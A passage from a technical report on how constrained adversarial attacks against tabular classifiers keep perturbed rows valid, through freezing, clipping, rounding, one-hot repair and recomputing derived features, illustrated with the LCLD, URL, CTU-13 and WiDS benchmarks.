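# Repair and projection operators for dependent features in iterative attacks on tabular models

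## Why gradient steps break tabular data

In tabular data, each row describes one object, such as a loan application, a web address or a hospital patient, and each column holds one feature. Banks, hospitals and network operators train machine learning models on such tables to predict whether a borrower will repay, a patient will survive, or network traffic comes from a botnet (a group of hijacked computers under one attacker's control).

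An attacker can often make a tabular model predict wrongly by changing a row slightly. But the columns of a table depend on one another. A loan's monthly installment follows from its amount, interest rate and term, so changing only the installment produces a row that no lender's system would. Repair and projection operators are functions that adjust such a row so that its values could be real. Researchers build them into attacks mostly to measure how well a model withstands rows it could actually receive.

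### Evasion attacks and projected gradient descent

In an evasion attack, the attacker searches for a modified row that a trained model misclassifies, without changing the model. The attacker may aim for any wrong class (an untargeted attack) or a specific one (a targeted attack). Most work on tabular data involves only two classes, so the two goals are the same.

Most attacks in this report use gradients, so the attacker must know the model's parameters (a white-box attack). Training a neural network adjusts the parameters to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is. A gradient attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the row to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the row has one entry per feature, which gives how fast the loss rises as that feature increases and all the others stay fixed.

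Projected gradient descent (PGD) turns this into a loop. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, give the update in essentially this form:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_S\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x\, l(h(x^t), y))\big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the row after $t$ steps, starting from the original row $x$, $h$ is the model, $y$ is the correct label, $l$ is the loss and $\alpha$ is the step size. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every feature with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by $\alpha$.

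The symbol $\Pi_S$ stands for the projection onto the perturbation budget. The budget $\epsilon$ is the largest distance allowed between the original row and the changed row, and $S$ is the set of all points within that distance. If the step lands inside $S$, the projection does nothing. If it lands outside, the projection moves it to the nearest point of $S$. For ordinary straight-line distance (the L2 norm) this shrinks the whole change by one factor:

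$$\Pi_S(z) = x + \min\left(1, \frac{\epsilon}{\lVert z - x\rVert_2}\right)(z - x)$$

A point at distance $2\epsilon$ therefore keeps half of its change in each feature. Another common choice is the L∞ norm, which measures the largest change in any single feature. Its projection clips each feature separately to within $\epsilon$ of its original value.

Researchers developed iterative attacks on images, where they work well because each pixel can take any value in its range regardless of the others. A slightly altered image is therefore still a valid image.

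### Four kinds of feature constraint

A feature constraint is a rule that every real row obeys, and a valid row is one that satisfies all the feature constraints, whether or not it fools the model. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, sort the constraints into four kinds:

- Immutability: the attacker cannot change the feature. A date of birth is one example, and so is any value that the lender sets.
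- Bounds: the feature has a lower and an upper limit.
- Type: the feature is continuous, discrete or categorical. Models usually receive a category as a one-hot encoding, a group of 0/1 features of which exactly one equals 1. A connection that uses the TCP protocol has a 1 under "tcp" and a 0 under "udp" and "icmp".
- Relations between features: a formula or inequality ties several features together.

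All four fit into one small grammar, which Simonetto and colleagues introduced in 2021. A numeric expression in this grammar is a constant, the current value of a feature $f$, the value $x_i$ that feature $i$ had in the original row, or two shorter expressions joined by one of the four arithmetic operations. The simplest constraint $\omega$ compares two expressions with one of the signs $<, \le, =, \ne, \ge, >$, or requires a feature to take a value from a given list. Longer constraints join shorter ones with "and" ($\wedge$) or "or" ($\vee$).

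The term $x_i$ is easy to overlook, but it lets a constraint compare the changed row with the one the attacker started from. Immutability becomes $f_i = x_i$. A rule that an attacker may add network connections but never remove them becomes $f_i \ge x_i$. The grammar has no "if", but "if $a > 0$ then $b > 0$" means the same as $(a \le 0) \vee (b > 0)$. It has no power operator either. The formula for a loan's installment,

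$$I = \frac{L\,R\,(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1},$$

with loan amount $L$, interest rate $R$ per payment period and term $T$, fits the grammar only where $T$ takes a limited number of whole values, since each power then unrolls into a product.

Some relations between features come from the world and others from how engineers built the table. Chernikova and Oprea (2019) give examples of both in *FENCE*, a framework for attacks on security classifiers. A TCP packet holds at most 1,500 bytes, which limits the ratio of bytes to packets in any real connection. If an engineer adds the minimum, average and maximum of some quantity as columns, the average has to lie between the other two. The installment is a derived feature because a formula determines its value from other features.

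Their definition of a feasible row is also stricter than a list of rules. A row is feasible only if the feature formulas could produce it from some raw data. A written list of rules guarantees only that every row from a real object passes. If the list is missing a rule, a row can pass without corresponding to any real object.

### What one step does to a valid row

The original row is valid because it came from a real object, but one gradient step usually makes it invalid. An immutable feature with a nonzero gradient changes, which violates its constraint. An integer feature stops being an integer after a nonzero step smaller than one. A bounded feature well inside its range stays valid for many small steps, but one already at its limit becomes invalid as soon as the gradient points outward.

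Equalities between features are the easiest constraints for gradient steps to break. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a systematic literature review, gives the example that total debt equals mortgage debt plus credit card debt. Suppose the three columns share one scale and all have nonzero gradients. The sign step adds $+\alpha$ or $-\alpha$ to each column, so the difference between the total and the sum of its parts changes by $\pm\alpha$ or $\pm 3\alpha$, never by zero. The first step therefore always breaks the equality, for any model.

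More generally, an equality can be written as $g(x) = 0$. After a step of size $\alpha$ in direction $s$, the error is about $\alpha\, \nabla g(x) \cdot s$, which vanishes only if the step is tangent to the surface $g(x) = 0$. If that surface is curved, as it is for the installment, even a tangent step leaves it by an amount of order $\alpha^2$. The loss gradient doesn't favour tangent directions, because each entry is computed with the other features held fixed.

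Projecting onto the budget does not repair the violated constraints, because it shrinks the change without regard to them. If a debt row is off by $3\alpha$, an L2 projection that halves its change leaves it off by $1.5\alpha$.

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly installment of 332.14. If an attack lowers the amount to 9,900 and raises the installment to 335, each change is small, but a loan of 9,900 on these terms has an installment of 328.82. A lender's software could detect the mismatch by recomputing the installment.

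### Evidence from published attacks

Chernikova and Oprea ran an attack without constraints on a classifier that separates malicious internet domains from harmless ones. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which also follows gradients but is not PGD: it minimises the size of the change plus a term that drops to zero once the model predicts the class the attacker wants. At a distance of 20 the attack succeeded 98% of the time. The resulting rows, however, lay outside the feasible region, and Chernikova and Oprea print one of them:

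| Feature | Original row | Attack output | Consistent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP addresses contacting the domain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Connections | 15 | 233.56 | 233.56 |
| Average connections per IP address | 15 | 59.94 | 233.56 |
| Average ratio of received to sent bytes | 8.27 | 204.01 | 204.01 |
| Maximum ratio | 8.27 | 240.02 | 204.01 |
| Minimum ratio | 8.27 | 119.12 | 204.01 |

Only one address contacts the domain, so the average number of connections per address must equal the total, but after the attack the total is 233.56 and the average is 59.94. For the same reason, the three byte ratios should be identical, but they are far apart. A row often needs more than one kind of repair. The consistent values in the last column fix these relations, but the number of connections still has a fractional part of 0.56, which breaks the type constraint.

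*Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (Grini, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) tested seven standard attacks, including PGD, against a neural network trained on NSL-KDD, a public dataset of network traffic. The highest share of invalid outputs it observed was 80.3%. PGD and its close relatives did poorly because they alter every feature at once. The Carlini-Wagner attack had the lowest share of invalid outputs because it keeps its changes small.

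The contrast with the impossible domain above, which the same attack produced, is probably due in part to the list of rules. The filter that Grini and colleagues describe rounds the 0/1 features first and then checks that the protocol, service and connection flag agree with one another. Rounding undoes a small change to a 0/1 feature, and the published filter contains no check on averages or totals. Adding rules could raise the number of invalid rows but not lower it, so the 80.3% is best read as a figure for one dataset and one set of checks. In the 2021 experiments by Simonetto and colleagues, PGD itself produced no valid rows on the two datasets where they tried it without any handling of relations between features.

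Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies that propose attacks on tabular models, 44 of which address feasibility in some way. Bounds and types, which the review merges into one "structural" group, are handled in 38 studies, immutable features in 33, and relations between features in 28. Only 13 studies handle all three groups. Relations are probably handled least often because they are the hardest to enforce. Of the 28 studies that enforce them, 19 do so explicitly, with projections, solvers or penalties, and 13 do so implicitly, usually with a generative model that should have learned the relations from data (some studies do both). The implicit approach looks weak, since the review cites a finding that up to 99% of rows from generative models for tables can violate the constraints.

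### Projection, repair and penalty

Researchers use three devices to deal with broken constraints, and the literature often blurs the words for them.

A projection sends a point to the nearest point of a given set $C$:

$$P_C(z) = \arg\min_{u \in C} \lVert u - z \rVert$$

Projection onto $C$ leaves a point that is already in $C$ where it is. If $C$ is closed and convex, meaning that it includes its boundary and contains the line segment between any two of its points, then each point has exactly one nearest point in $C$ under the L2 norm. Otherwise there may be several. For example, if $C = \{0, 1\}$, then 0.5 is equally far from both points. The budget step in PGD projects onto the set $S$ around the original row.

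A repair operator is any map $R$ that changes a row so that some or all constraints hold again. If $\Omega$ is the full set of constraints and $\Omega'$ is the part that the operator handles, the requirement is

$$R(z) \models \Omega', \qquad \Omega' \subseteq \Omega,$$

where $\models$ means "satisfies". There is no condition on distance. Every projection onto the set of valid rows is a repair operator, but many repair operators are not projections.

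The domain row makes the difference concrete. Look only at the two features that must be equal, the total of 233.56 and the average of 59.94. A repair operator that recomputes the average from the total returns 233.56 for both, having moved the row by 173.62. The L2 projection meets in the middle, at 146.75 for both, and moves the row by about 122.8. Both results satisfy the equality. The projection stays closer to the attack's output, but it gives up a large part of the change to the total, which the attack may have needed to fool the model. (Attacks normally scale features to a common range before measuring distance, and this would shift the midpoint.)

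A penalty does not move the row at all. It is a term in the attack's objective that grows with constraint violation, and it acts by bending the gradient. The 2021 framework translates each part of the grammar into such a term. With $A$ and $B$ for any two numeric expressions, the translation is:

| Constraint | Penalty |
|---|---|
| $A = B$ | the gap between them, $\lvert A - B \rvert$ |
| $A \le B$ | the excess of $A$ over $B$, or 0 if there is none |
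| $A < B$ | the same, after adding a tiny constant to $A$ |
| $A$ takes a value from a list | distance to the closest value on the list |
| two constraints joined by "and" | sum of the two penalties |
| two constraints joined by "or" | smaller of the two penalties |

The attack then looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \epsilon} \; l(h(x+\delta), y) - \sum_{\omega_i \in \Omega} \mathrm{penalty}(x+\delta, \omega_i)$$

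For the domain row, the equality between total and average contributes a penalty of 173.62, and the gradient of that term moves the two values closer together. But a penalty doesn't guarantee a valid row, because the attack will keep violating a constraint if doing so raises the loss by more than the penalty. A projection onto the valid rows removes all violations, if it can be computed. A repair operator removes all violations of the constraints it covers, but a later operation may reintroduce them.

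Published work does not always use the terms with these meanings. Grini and colleagues describe projecting attack outputs onto the space of valid inputs, but their procedure filters out invalid rows. Simonetto and colleagues say the repair operator in their 2024 attack "projects back" each row into the valid space, but it sets a derived feature to the value of its formula, as in the 233.56 example, without searching for the nearest valid row.

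### When an attack counts as successful

An output $x'$ of the attack has to pass three tests. The 2024 paper implements them as a single check:

1. The row is valid: $x' \models \Omega$.
2. The model misclassifies it: $H(x') \ne y$, where $H$ gives the predicted class.
3. It stays within the budget: $\lVert x' - x \rVert_p \le \epsilon$.

Robust accuracy is the share of rows that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, with invalid outputs counted as failed attacks. Suppose a model classifies 70 of 100 rows correctly. The attack skips the other 30, which already count as errors. From the 70, it produces 40 rows that fool the model, but 15 of those break a constraint or exceed the budget. Only 25 attacks succeed, so robust accuracy is 45%. Counting all 40 as successes would give 30% and understate the model's robustness.

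Dyrmishi and colleagues define the attack success rate as misclassified outputs divided by all outputs, with no validity condition, so an 80% rate in one study and a 20% rate in another may describe the same attack. Robust accuracy with the validity test is only an upper limit on a model's real robustness. If an attack never produces a valid row, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy, and the model can look safe merely because the attack was bad at obeying constraints.

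A row that passes all three tests may still be useless to a real attacker. In network traffic, the shortest gap between packets cannot be longer than the longest gap, and enforcing that rule makes a row valid. *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (2023) also requires the altered traffic to still carry out its intended cyber-attack. The three tests check this only to the extent that the constraints include it.

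### Four benchmark datasets

Much of the evidence on repair operators comes from four datasets, which Simonetto and colleagues use together in their 2024 paper. They attack only rows of the class that matters in practice (bad loans, phishing addresses, botnet traffic, patients who died) and limit every perturbation to an L2 distance of 0.5.

| Dataset | Prediction task | Rows | Features | Relations between features |
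|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | Will a loan be repaid? | 1,220,092 | 47 after one-hot encoding | 10: 3 linear, 7 non-linear |
| URL | Is a web address a phishing address? | 11,430 | 63 | 14: 7 linear, 7 if-then |
| CTU-13 | Does traffic come from a botnet? | 198,128 | 756 | 360: 326 linear, 34 non-linear |
| WiDS | Will an intensive care patient survive? | 91,713 | 186 | 30: all linear |

LCLD comes from the public records of Lending Club, a loan company. It has 10 relations, including the installment formula, 19 immutable features, which the lender controls, and 94 bounds. The bounds are the smallest and largest values in the training data for each of the 47 inputs. They are a practical choice more than a rule of lending, since a real applicant could earn more than anyone in the training set and would then count as invalid.

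The URL data describes web addresses by counts and lengths. One of its linear relations requires the hostname to be no longer than the whole address. An if-then relation requires an address with at least one "http" to contain at least one slash.

CTU-13 has by far the most constraints. Chernikova and Oprea built its features from traffic at the CTU University in the Czech Republic. They grouped connections by port and time window, then recorded the total, minimum and maximum bytes, packets and duration for each group. An attacker cannot change 324 of the 756 features. Because a packet can hold at most 1,500 bytes, each port's byte and packet features constrain each other.

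WiDS contains medical records from intensive care units. Its 30 relations are linear, the simplest kind among the four datasets, though the URL dataset has fewer relations.

The counts in the table differ from the main text of the 2024 paper, where Simonetto and colleagues call all 14 URL relations and all 360 CTU-13 relations linear. Their appendix divides the URL relations into 7 linear and 7 Boolean ones, and in 2021 they had already counted 34 non-linear relations in CTU-13. These detailed counts are preferable. A method that handles only linear constraints would cover every relation in WiDS, about nine in ten in CTU-13, half in the URL data and 3 of the 10 in LCLD.

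## Freezing, clipping and rounding single features

Immutability, bound and type constraints each apply to a single feature, so an attack can enforce them without knowing how features depend on one another. The operators that enforce them take a line or two of code, but running them at the wrong point in the attack loop can waste much of the perturbation budget or stop a feature from changing at all.

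### Freezing immutable features

An attack can freeze a feature by masking the gradient, which means setting that feature's entry to zero so that the step doesn't change it. It can also let the step change the feature and then restore the original value.

Masking needs care when the attack takes L2 steps. Such an attack divides the gradient by its own length, so that every step has length $\alpha$ whatever the size of the gradient. Take a gradient of (3, 4) and freeze the second feature. If the mask comes before the division, (3, 0) becomes (1, 0), and the step has its full length. If the mask comes after, the division turns (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8), the mask leaves (0.6, 0), and the attack moves only 0.6 as far. In general a late mask $m$ (1 for mutable features, 0 for frozen ones) shortens the step to

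$$\alpha\,\frac{\lVert m \odot g\rVert_2}{\lVert g\rVert_2},$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

Published attacks differ in whether they mask immutable features before or after normalising the gradient. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues computed the gradient over the mutable features only, which keeps the step at full length. The formula in the 2023 preprint *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues) masks a gradient that is already normalised, which can shorten the step. On CTU-13, where 324 of the 756 features are immutable, a gradient with entries of equal size would keep $\sqrt{432/756}$, or about 76%, of its step. The loss is much larger when the model relies mostly on frozen features. For example, a gradient of 0.1 on the mutable feature and 10 on the frozen one leaves about 1% of the step. A larger $\alpha$ does not compensate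 well because the lost share changes from row to row and from step to step. The order makes no difference for sign steps, since the sign of one entry does not depend on the others.

Writing the original value back is a projection onto the set of rows in which that feature has its original value. The result depends on whether this happens before or after the budget projection. Suppose the attack has changed two features by (3, 4), the second feature is frozen, and the budget is 1. Restoring first gives (3, 0), and the budget projection then gives (1, 0), the nearest point that satisfies both rules. Shrinking to the budget first gives (0.6, 0.8), and restoring then leaves only (0.6, 0), because part of the budget went to a change that was then undone. Later steps recover some of this loss. With steps of $0.2\epsilon$ in the direction (0.6, 0.8), the shrink-then-restore loop still reaches $0.99\epsilon$,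 but with steps of $2\epsilon$ it levels off at about $0.78\epsilon$.

Restoring features only once, after the attack ends, is even riskier, because the attack may have succeeded by changing a feature that the repair then resets.

Some features can move in only one direction. For example, a botnet's connection count may rise from 15 but not fall. For a feature that can only increase, the operator is $\max(z_i, x_i)$, where $z_i$ is the value after the step and $x_i$ is the original value. The lower bound is each row's original value, so it differs from row to row.

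The mask should zero such a feature's gradient entry only while the feature is at its limit and the gradient points past it. Zeroing every downward entry would be too strict, because once the count has risen to 18, a return to 16 is legal and may help the attack. The same rule applies to ordinary bounds. A feature pushing against its bound takes up step length just as a frozen feature does, so an L2 attack should mask it before normalising.

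### Clipping to bounds

Lower and upper bounds on every feature together form a box. Clipping raises any value below its lower bound to that bound, lowers any value above its upper bound to that bound, and leaves other values unchanged. This is the exact projection onto the box because the squared distance between two rows is a sum with one term per feature, and each bound involves only one feature, so each term can be minimized independently.

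An L∞ budget is a box too, so for each feature the two sets of limits merge into one interval:

$$\max(l_i,\, x_i - \epsilon)\;\le\; u_i \;\le\; \min(b_i,\, x_i + \epsilon)$$

Here $l_i$ and $b_i$ are the bounds of feature $i$ and $u_i$ is its new value. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) notes that the same holds for images, where clipping in PGD projects onto the budget and the pixel range at once. An attack can also clip to the budget and the bounds separately, and *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that either order gives the exact result.

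### Bounds together with an L2 budget

With an L2 budget, projecting onto the budget and then clipping to the feature bounds can leave part of the budget unused. Take an original row $x_0 = (0.9, 0.5)$, bounds of 0 and 1 on both features, a budget of 0.5, and a step that reaches $z = (1.7, 1.1)$. The change is (0.8, 0.6), with length 1, so the budget projection halves it and gives (1.3, 0.8). Clipping then gives (1.0, 0.8), which is only 0.316 from the original row, so more than a third of the budget is unused.

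| Method | Result | Distance from $x_0$ | Distance from $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink to the budget, then clip | (1.0, 0.8) | 0.316 | 0.762 |
| Clip, then shrink to the budget | (0.998, 0.990) | 0.500 | 0.710 |
| Exact projection | (1.0, 0.990) | 0.500 | 0.709 |

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* proves that both sequences always produce a row that obeys the bounds and the budget. Clipping a row inside the budget can only bring it closer to $x_0$, and shrinking a row inside the box towards $x_0$ keeps it inside the box. Both arguments assume that $x_0$ obeys the bounds, which may not hold when the bounds are the extremes of the training data and the attacked row comes from a test set. The same paper reports that clipping first usually gives a row much closer to the exact projection, as in the example.

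The exact projection solves

$$\min_u \tfrac12\lVert u - z\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad l \le u \le b, \quad \lVert u - x_0\rVert_2 \le \epsilon .$$

The standard method moves the budget into the objective with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, which acts as a price on distance from the original row. Each feature then contributes two squares, and completing the square merges them:

$$\tfrac12 (u_i - z_i)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(u_i - x_{0,i})^2 = \tfrac{1+\lambda}{2}\left(u_i - \frac{z_i + \lambda x_{0,i}}{1+\lambda}\right)^2 + \text{constant}$$

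This is a parabola in $u_i$, so its lowest point within the bounds is the vertex, clipped. The solution is therefore

$$u(\lambda) = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{z + \lambda x_0}{1+\lambda}\right) = \mathrm{clip}\big(x_0 + t\,(z - x_0)\big), \qquad t = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

So the exact answer also shrinks the change and then clips it. The naive sequence gets only the factor $t$ wrong, because it picks the value that would fit without the later clipping.

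What remains is to find $\lambda$. If $\mathrm{clip}(z)$ already lies within the budget, then $\lambda = 0$ and the work is done. Otherwise the attack needs the $\lambda$ at which the clipped row lies exactly $\epsilon$ from the original. Write $d_i = |z_i - x_{0,i}|$ for the change in feature $i$ and $r_i$ for the room between the original value and the bound in the direction of the change. The condition is

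$$\sum_i \min(t\,d_i,\; r_i)^2 = \epsilon^2 .$$

The left side never decreases as $t$ grows, so bisection works. In the example, $t = 0.5$ gives a distance of 0.316 and $t = 0.75$ gives 0.461, both too short, while $t = 0.875$ gives 0.534, which is too long. Thirty halvings determine $t$ to about one part in a billion, and each takes one pass over the features. Solving the example by hand is quicker because the first feature has hit its limit of 0.1. This leaves $0.36\,t^2 = 0.24$, so $t \approx 0.816$ and $\lambda \approx 0.225$. The second feature ends at $0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.816 \approx 0.990$.

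Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, solve the same equation without bisection. They wanted to add noise of a given size to images, but clipping made the noise smaller. Their method squares both sides of the equation, which makes the left side piecewise linear in $t^2$, with a kink wherever a feature reaches its bound. It then sorts the kinks, finds the segment in which the total reaches $\epsilon^2$ and solves one linear equation there. An attack can use this method as a projection if it first checks whether clipping alone meets the budget. Without that check, the method would enlarge small changes to fill the budget.

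The evidence that exact projection makes attacks stronger is clearest for the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Croce and Hein (2021) showed in *Mind the Box* that shrinking to an L1 budget and then clipping never lands farther from the original than the exact projection and often lands nearer, which leaves parts of the allowed set out of the attack's reach. They ran several L1 attacks with each projection, for 100 steps on 1,000 small colour images, against two models. The exact projection improved the attack in almost all cases, and it takes no more computation than sorting the features.

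The L2 case probably matters more for tables than for images, although these comparisons all use images. An L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each of the 3,072 values of a small colour image by 0.009, but each of the 47 inputs of LCLD by 0.073. Many table columns also start at a bound, as every 0/1 column does, so clipping will act on a far larger share of the inputs than it does in images.

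### Rounding integers

Rounding to the nearest whole number is the exact projection onto the integers, but rounding after every step can prevent a feature from changing. An integer feature at 3 that moves by 0.4 reaches 3.4 and rounds back to 3, and the next step starts again from 3. The feature never changes unless a single step moves it by at least half a unit, even if the gradient consistently points upward.

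An attack can instead leave the value fractional and round once at the end. It can also accumulate: it stores the unrounded value, shows the model the rounded one, and adds each step to the stored value. For a feature that starts at 3 and rises by 0.4 per step, the model receives these values:

| Step | Round at every step | Round at the end | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.8 | 4 |
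| 3 | 3 | 4.2 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.6 | 5 |
| Final row | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Rounding only at the end lets the feature move, but until then the attack works on rows that cannot exist. The final rounding may shift every integer feature by up to half a unit, which can push a row that has only just crossed the model's decision boundary back over it, with no steps left to correct it. Accumulating updates in an unrounded stored value avoids this, because the model is always given whole numbers and the attack can stop as soon as one of those rows succeeds. However, the gradient is computed at the rounded row and applied to the stored value, so it may differ slightly from the gradient at the stored value. The stored value also needs clipping, or it can drift far past a bound and take many steps to return.

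The repair in the 2023 preprint rounds towards the original value at every step. If the original is 3, then 4.7 becomes 4 and 1.2 becomes 2. The rounded value always lies between the original and the attacked one, so the rounding cannot break a bound or exceed the budget. The drawback is that a feature now has to move a whole unit in one step.

That is hard to achieve with CPGD (constrained PGD), the simpler of the preprint's two gradient attacks, which adds constraint penalties and a repair operator to the PGD loop. With the budget of 0.5 and the ten iterations that Simonetto and colleagues used, the printed schedule gives a first step of length 0.05 and makes each later step a tenth of the one before. If features are scaled to run from 0 to 1, an integer column that spans fewer than 20 units could then never change. The adaptive version, CAPGD, starts with steps of twice the budget, so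 it does not have this problem at first.

Even so, CPGD was the stronger attack on one of the LCLD networks, cutting robust accuracy to 1.9%, compared with 26.5% for CAPGD. Either the attack succeeded mainly by changing continuous features such as loan amounts, or the code used larger steps than the printed formula specifies. TabPGD, the gradient attack in *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025), also rounds integers at every step, and its steps are only 1/3,000 of a feature's range.

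These methods treat each integer separately. Integers linked by a sum or another linear rule are much harder to handle, because rounding one of them can break the rule.

### Repairing one-hot categories

A gradient step turns a one-hot group such as (1, 0, 0) into something like (0.7, 0.4, 0.1). The usual repair sets the largest entry to 1 and the others to 0. This is an exact projection as well. The squared distance from a vector $v$ to the one-hot vector with its 1 in position $j$ is $\lVert v\rVert_2^2 - 2v_j + 1$, which is smallest where $v_j$ is largest. (Enforcing only the rule that the entries sum to 1 would be a linear projection, and it could leave a row that is 60% TCP and 40% UDP.)

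Small steps fail here for the same reason as with integers. If the repair runs after every step, it resets the group to (1, 0, 0) unless that single step raises another category's value above the original's. Accumulating across steps helps here too. TabPGD, for example, sums the gradients of the categorical columns over all iterations and picks the category with the largest total.

The budget can rule out a change of category. The smallest change that makes a second one-hot entry equal to the first is to lower one and raise the other by 0.5 each, which has an L2 length of 0.71. If the repair then changes the category, the row is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ from the original. The benchmarks use a budget of 0.5, so largest-entry repair will always return the original category if the one-hot columns count towards the distance like any other 0/1 feature. Flipping a single 0/1 column also exceeds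 this budget, since it moves the row a distance of 1.

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) compared attacks with and without these repairs in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*. They trained CatBoost, a model built from decision trees, to recognise attacks in network traffic from four features: the bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the connection state. They attacked 1,000 test rows, mainly with iterative methods that use only the model's predictions, because CatBoost has no gradient. They ran one of these methods, HopSkipJumpAttack, once as published and once with a final repair that rounded the byte count and kept the largest entry of each one-hot group.

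Without the repair, the connection-state columns, which should hold only 0 and 1, reached values as high as 247,739. Each column averaged more than 700, although in valid data the column averages sum to 1. With the repair, every row had exactly one state. Of the 371 rows that began in state RST (a connection cut off by a reset), 126 ended in another state, and some rows moved into states that none of the 1,000 original rows had.

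With the repair, HopSkipJumpAttack changed the model's prediction for 42.9% of rows, down from 81.8% without it. BoundaryAttack, a related method, fell from 68.8% to 9.4%. Part of the drop comes from repairing late, because both attacks searched among impossible rows and the repair then moved their results to points they had never tested. A2PM, an attack designed for tabular data, changed 89.2% of predictions on the same rows without any repair afterwards. Silva and colleagues propose enforcing validity at each step as future work. The repair covered the protocol, the state and the byte count together, so the drop cannot be attributed to the state alone.

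Silva and colleagues also report 0.12% for the unrepaired attack. This figure is the 81.8% multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the typical distance between attacked and original rows grows past a threshold, so it is not the share of valid rows. The unrepaired rows had a typical distance of 147 against a threshold of about 4, so the factor was close to zero.

The threshold is generous because it allows 2 for each categorical feature, the distance that one change of category adds, plus a little for the numeric features. The repaired rows had a distance of 4.0, just under the limit, which is the distance when both protocol and state have changed. The repair also handles protocol and state separately, so it could give a row the UDP protocol and a reset state that exists only in TCP, and the row would still pass the check.

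## Recomputing derived features from their inputs

Freezing, clipping and rounding cannot restore an equality between features, because the correct value of a derived feature depends on the rest of the row. The most direct remedy is to let the attack change the whole row and then recalculate the derived feature from its formula. CAPGD, the adaptive attack that Simonetto and colleagues published in 2024, does this. Its 2021 predecessor, CPGD, has a broader but vaguer repair function. FENCE, the framework by Chernikova and Oprea, instead changes related features together to keep the row valid.

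### What the repair in CPGD covers

CPGD enforces most relations through penalties, whose gradients steer the attack. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues allowed only convex penalties into the gradient. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. A repair function $R$ handles the constraints that this leaves out. One iteration is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_S\Big(R\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x l(h(x^t), y) - \textstyle\sum_{\phi}\nabla_x\,\mathrm{penalty}(x^t, \phi)\big)\big)\Big),$$

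where the sum runs over the constraints $\phi$ with convex penalties.

Two LCLD constraints fall outside that sum. TabularBench, a library of datasets and attacks from the same research group, restricts a loan's term to 36 or 60 months. The penalty is the distance to the closer of the two values, so it is zero at 36 and 60 months but 12 at 48 months, which makes it nonconvex.

No convex penalty can represent the installment formula. The rows on which a convex penalty equals zero form a convex set, so the midpoint between two valid rows would also have to be valid. For example, a 36-month loan of 10,000 at 1% a month has an installment of 332.14, and one of 20,000 at 2% has an installment of 784.66. Their midpoint is a loan of 15,000 at 1.5% with an installment of 558.40, but the formula gives 542.29.

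This depends on which features the attacker controls. If the lender sets the rate and the term, the installment $I$ is a constant times the loan amount $L$, about $0.0332\,L$ in this example. The penalty $\lvert I - 0.0332\,L\rvert$ is then convex, and CPGD can use its gradient.

Simonetto and colleagues describe the purpose of $R$ but give no algorithm for it. On LCLD, CPGD found valid rows within the budget for 61.68% of the loans, whereas plain PGD found none. CPGD found a valid row that also fooled the network for only 9.85% of the loans. CPGD adds both the penalties and the repair to PGD, so these figures do not separate their effects.

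### The narrower operator in CAPGD

CAPGD repairs only constraints of the form $f = \psi$, where $f$ is a single feature and $\psi$ is an expression over other features:

$$R_\Omega(x)_f = \begin{cases}\psi(x) & \text{if } \Omega \text{ contains a constraint } f = \psi,\\ x_f & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Only penalties act on inequalities and if-then rules between features. In the URL dataset, for example, the hostname can be no longer than the address, so the repair has no value to recompute. That probably explains why removing the repair in an ablation weakened the attack only on LCLD.

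The repair overwrites whichever feature the user puts alone on the left of the equation. If the user rewrites "total debt equals mortgage plus card debt" as "mortgage equals total debt minus card debt", an attack that raises only the card debt ends with a smaller mortgage and an unchanged total. The penalty, in contrast, is the same however the user arranges the equation.

The documentation of TabularBench shows the same behaviour in the released software. Its example declares the constraint $F_0 = F_1 + F_2$ and passes three rows to the repair:

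| Row before repair | Row after repair |
|---|---|
| (0, 1, 2) | (3, 1, 2) |
| (3, 4, 5) | (9, 4, 5) |
| (6, 7, 8) | (15, 7, 8) |

The repair overwrites the first feature and leaves its inputs alone.

Each CAPGD iteration takes a gradient step, projects the row onto the budget, blends the result with the previous move (momentum), projects again and then repairs the row. In CPGD's 2021 formula, repair comes before projection. The order affects which constraints the final row satisfies. The first CAPGD step has no repair in the algorithm as Simonetto and colleagues print it, so the attack may compute its second gradient at an invalid row. The TabularBench implementation has separate settings for repairing equalities at every iteration and once more at the end, and both are on by default.

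### Recomputing one installment

The formula only makes sense in the original units, but models usually receive scaled features. Suppose the scaling maps amounts from 0 to 40,000, installments from 0 to 1,600, monthly rates from 0 to 2.5% and terms from 36 to 60 months onto the range 0 to 1. The original loan is 10,000 at 1% over 36 months. The attack has raised the scaled amount from 0.25 to 0.275 and has pushed the scaled installment down to 0.19. The repair then takes four steps:

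1. Undo the scaling. The row now reads: amount 11,000, rate 0.01, term 36, installment 304.
2. Order the formulas so that every input is final before a formula uses it. Here the amount, rate and term come before the installment.
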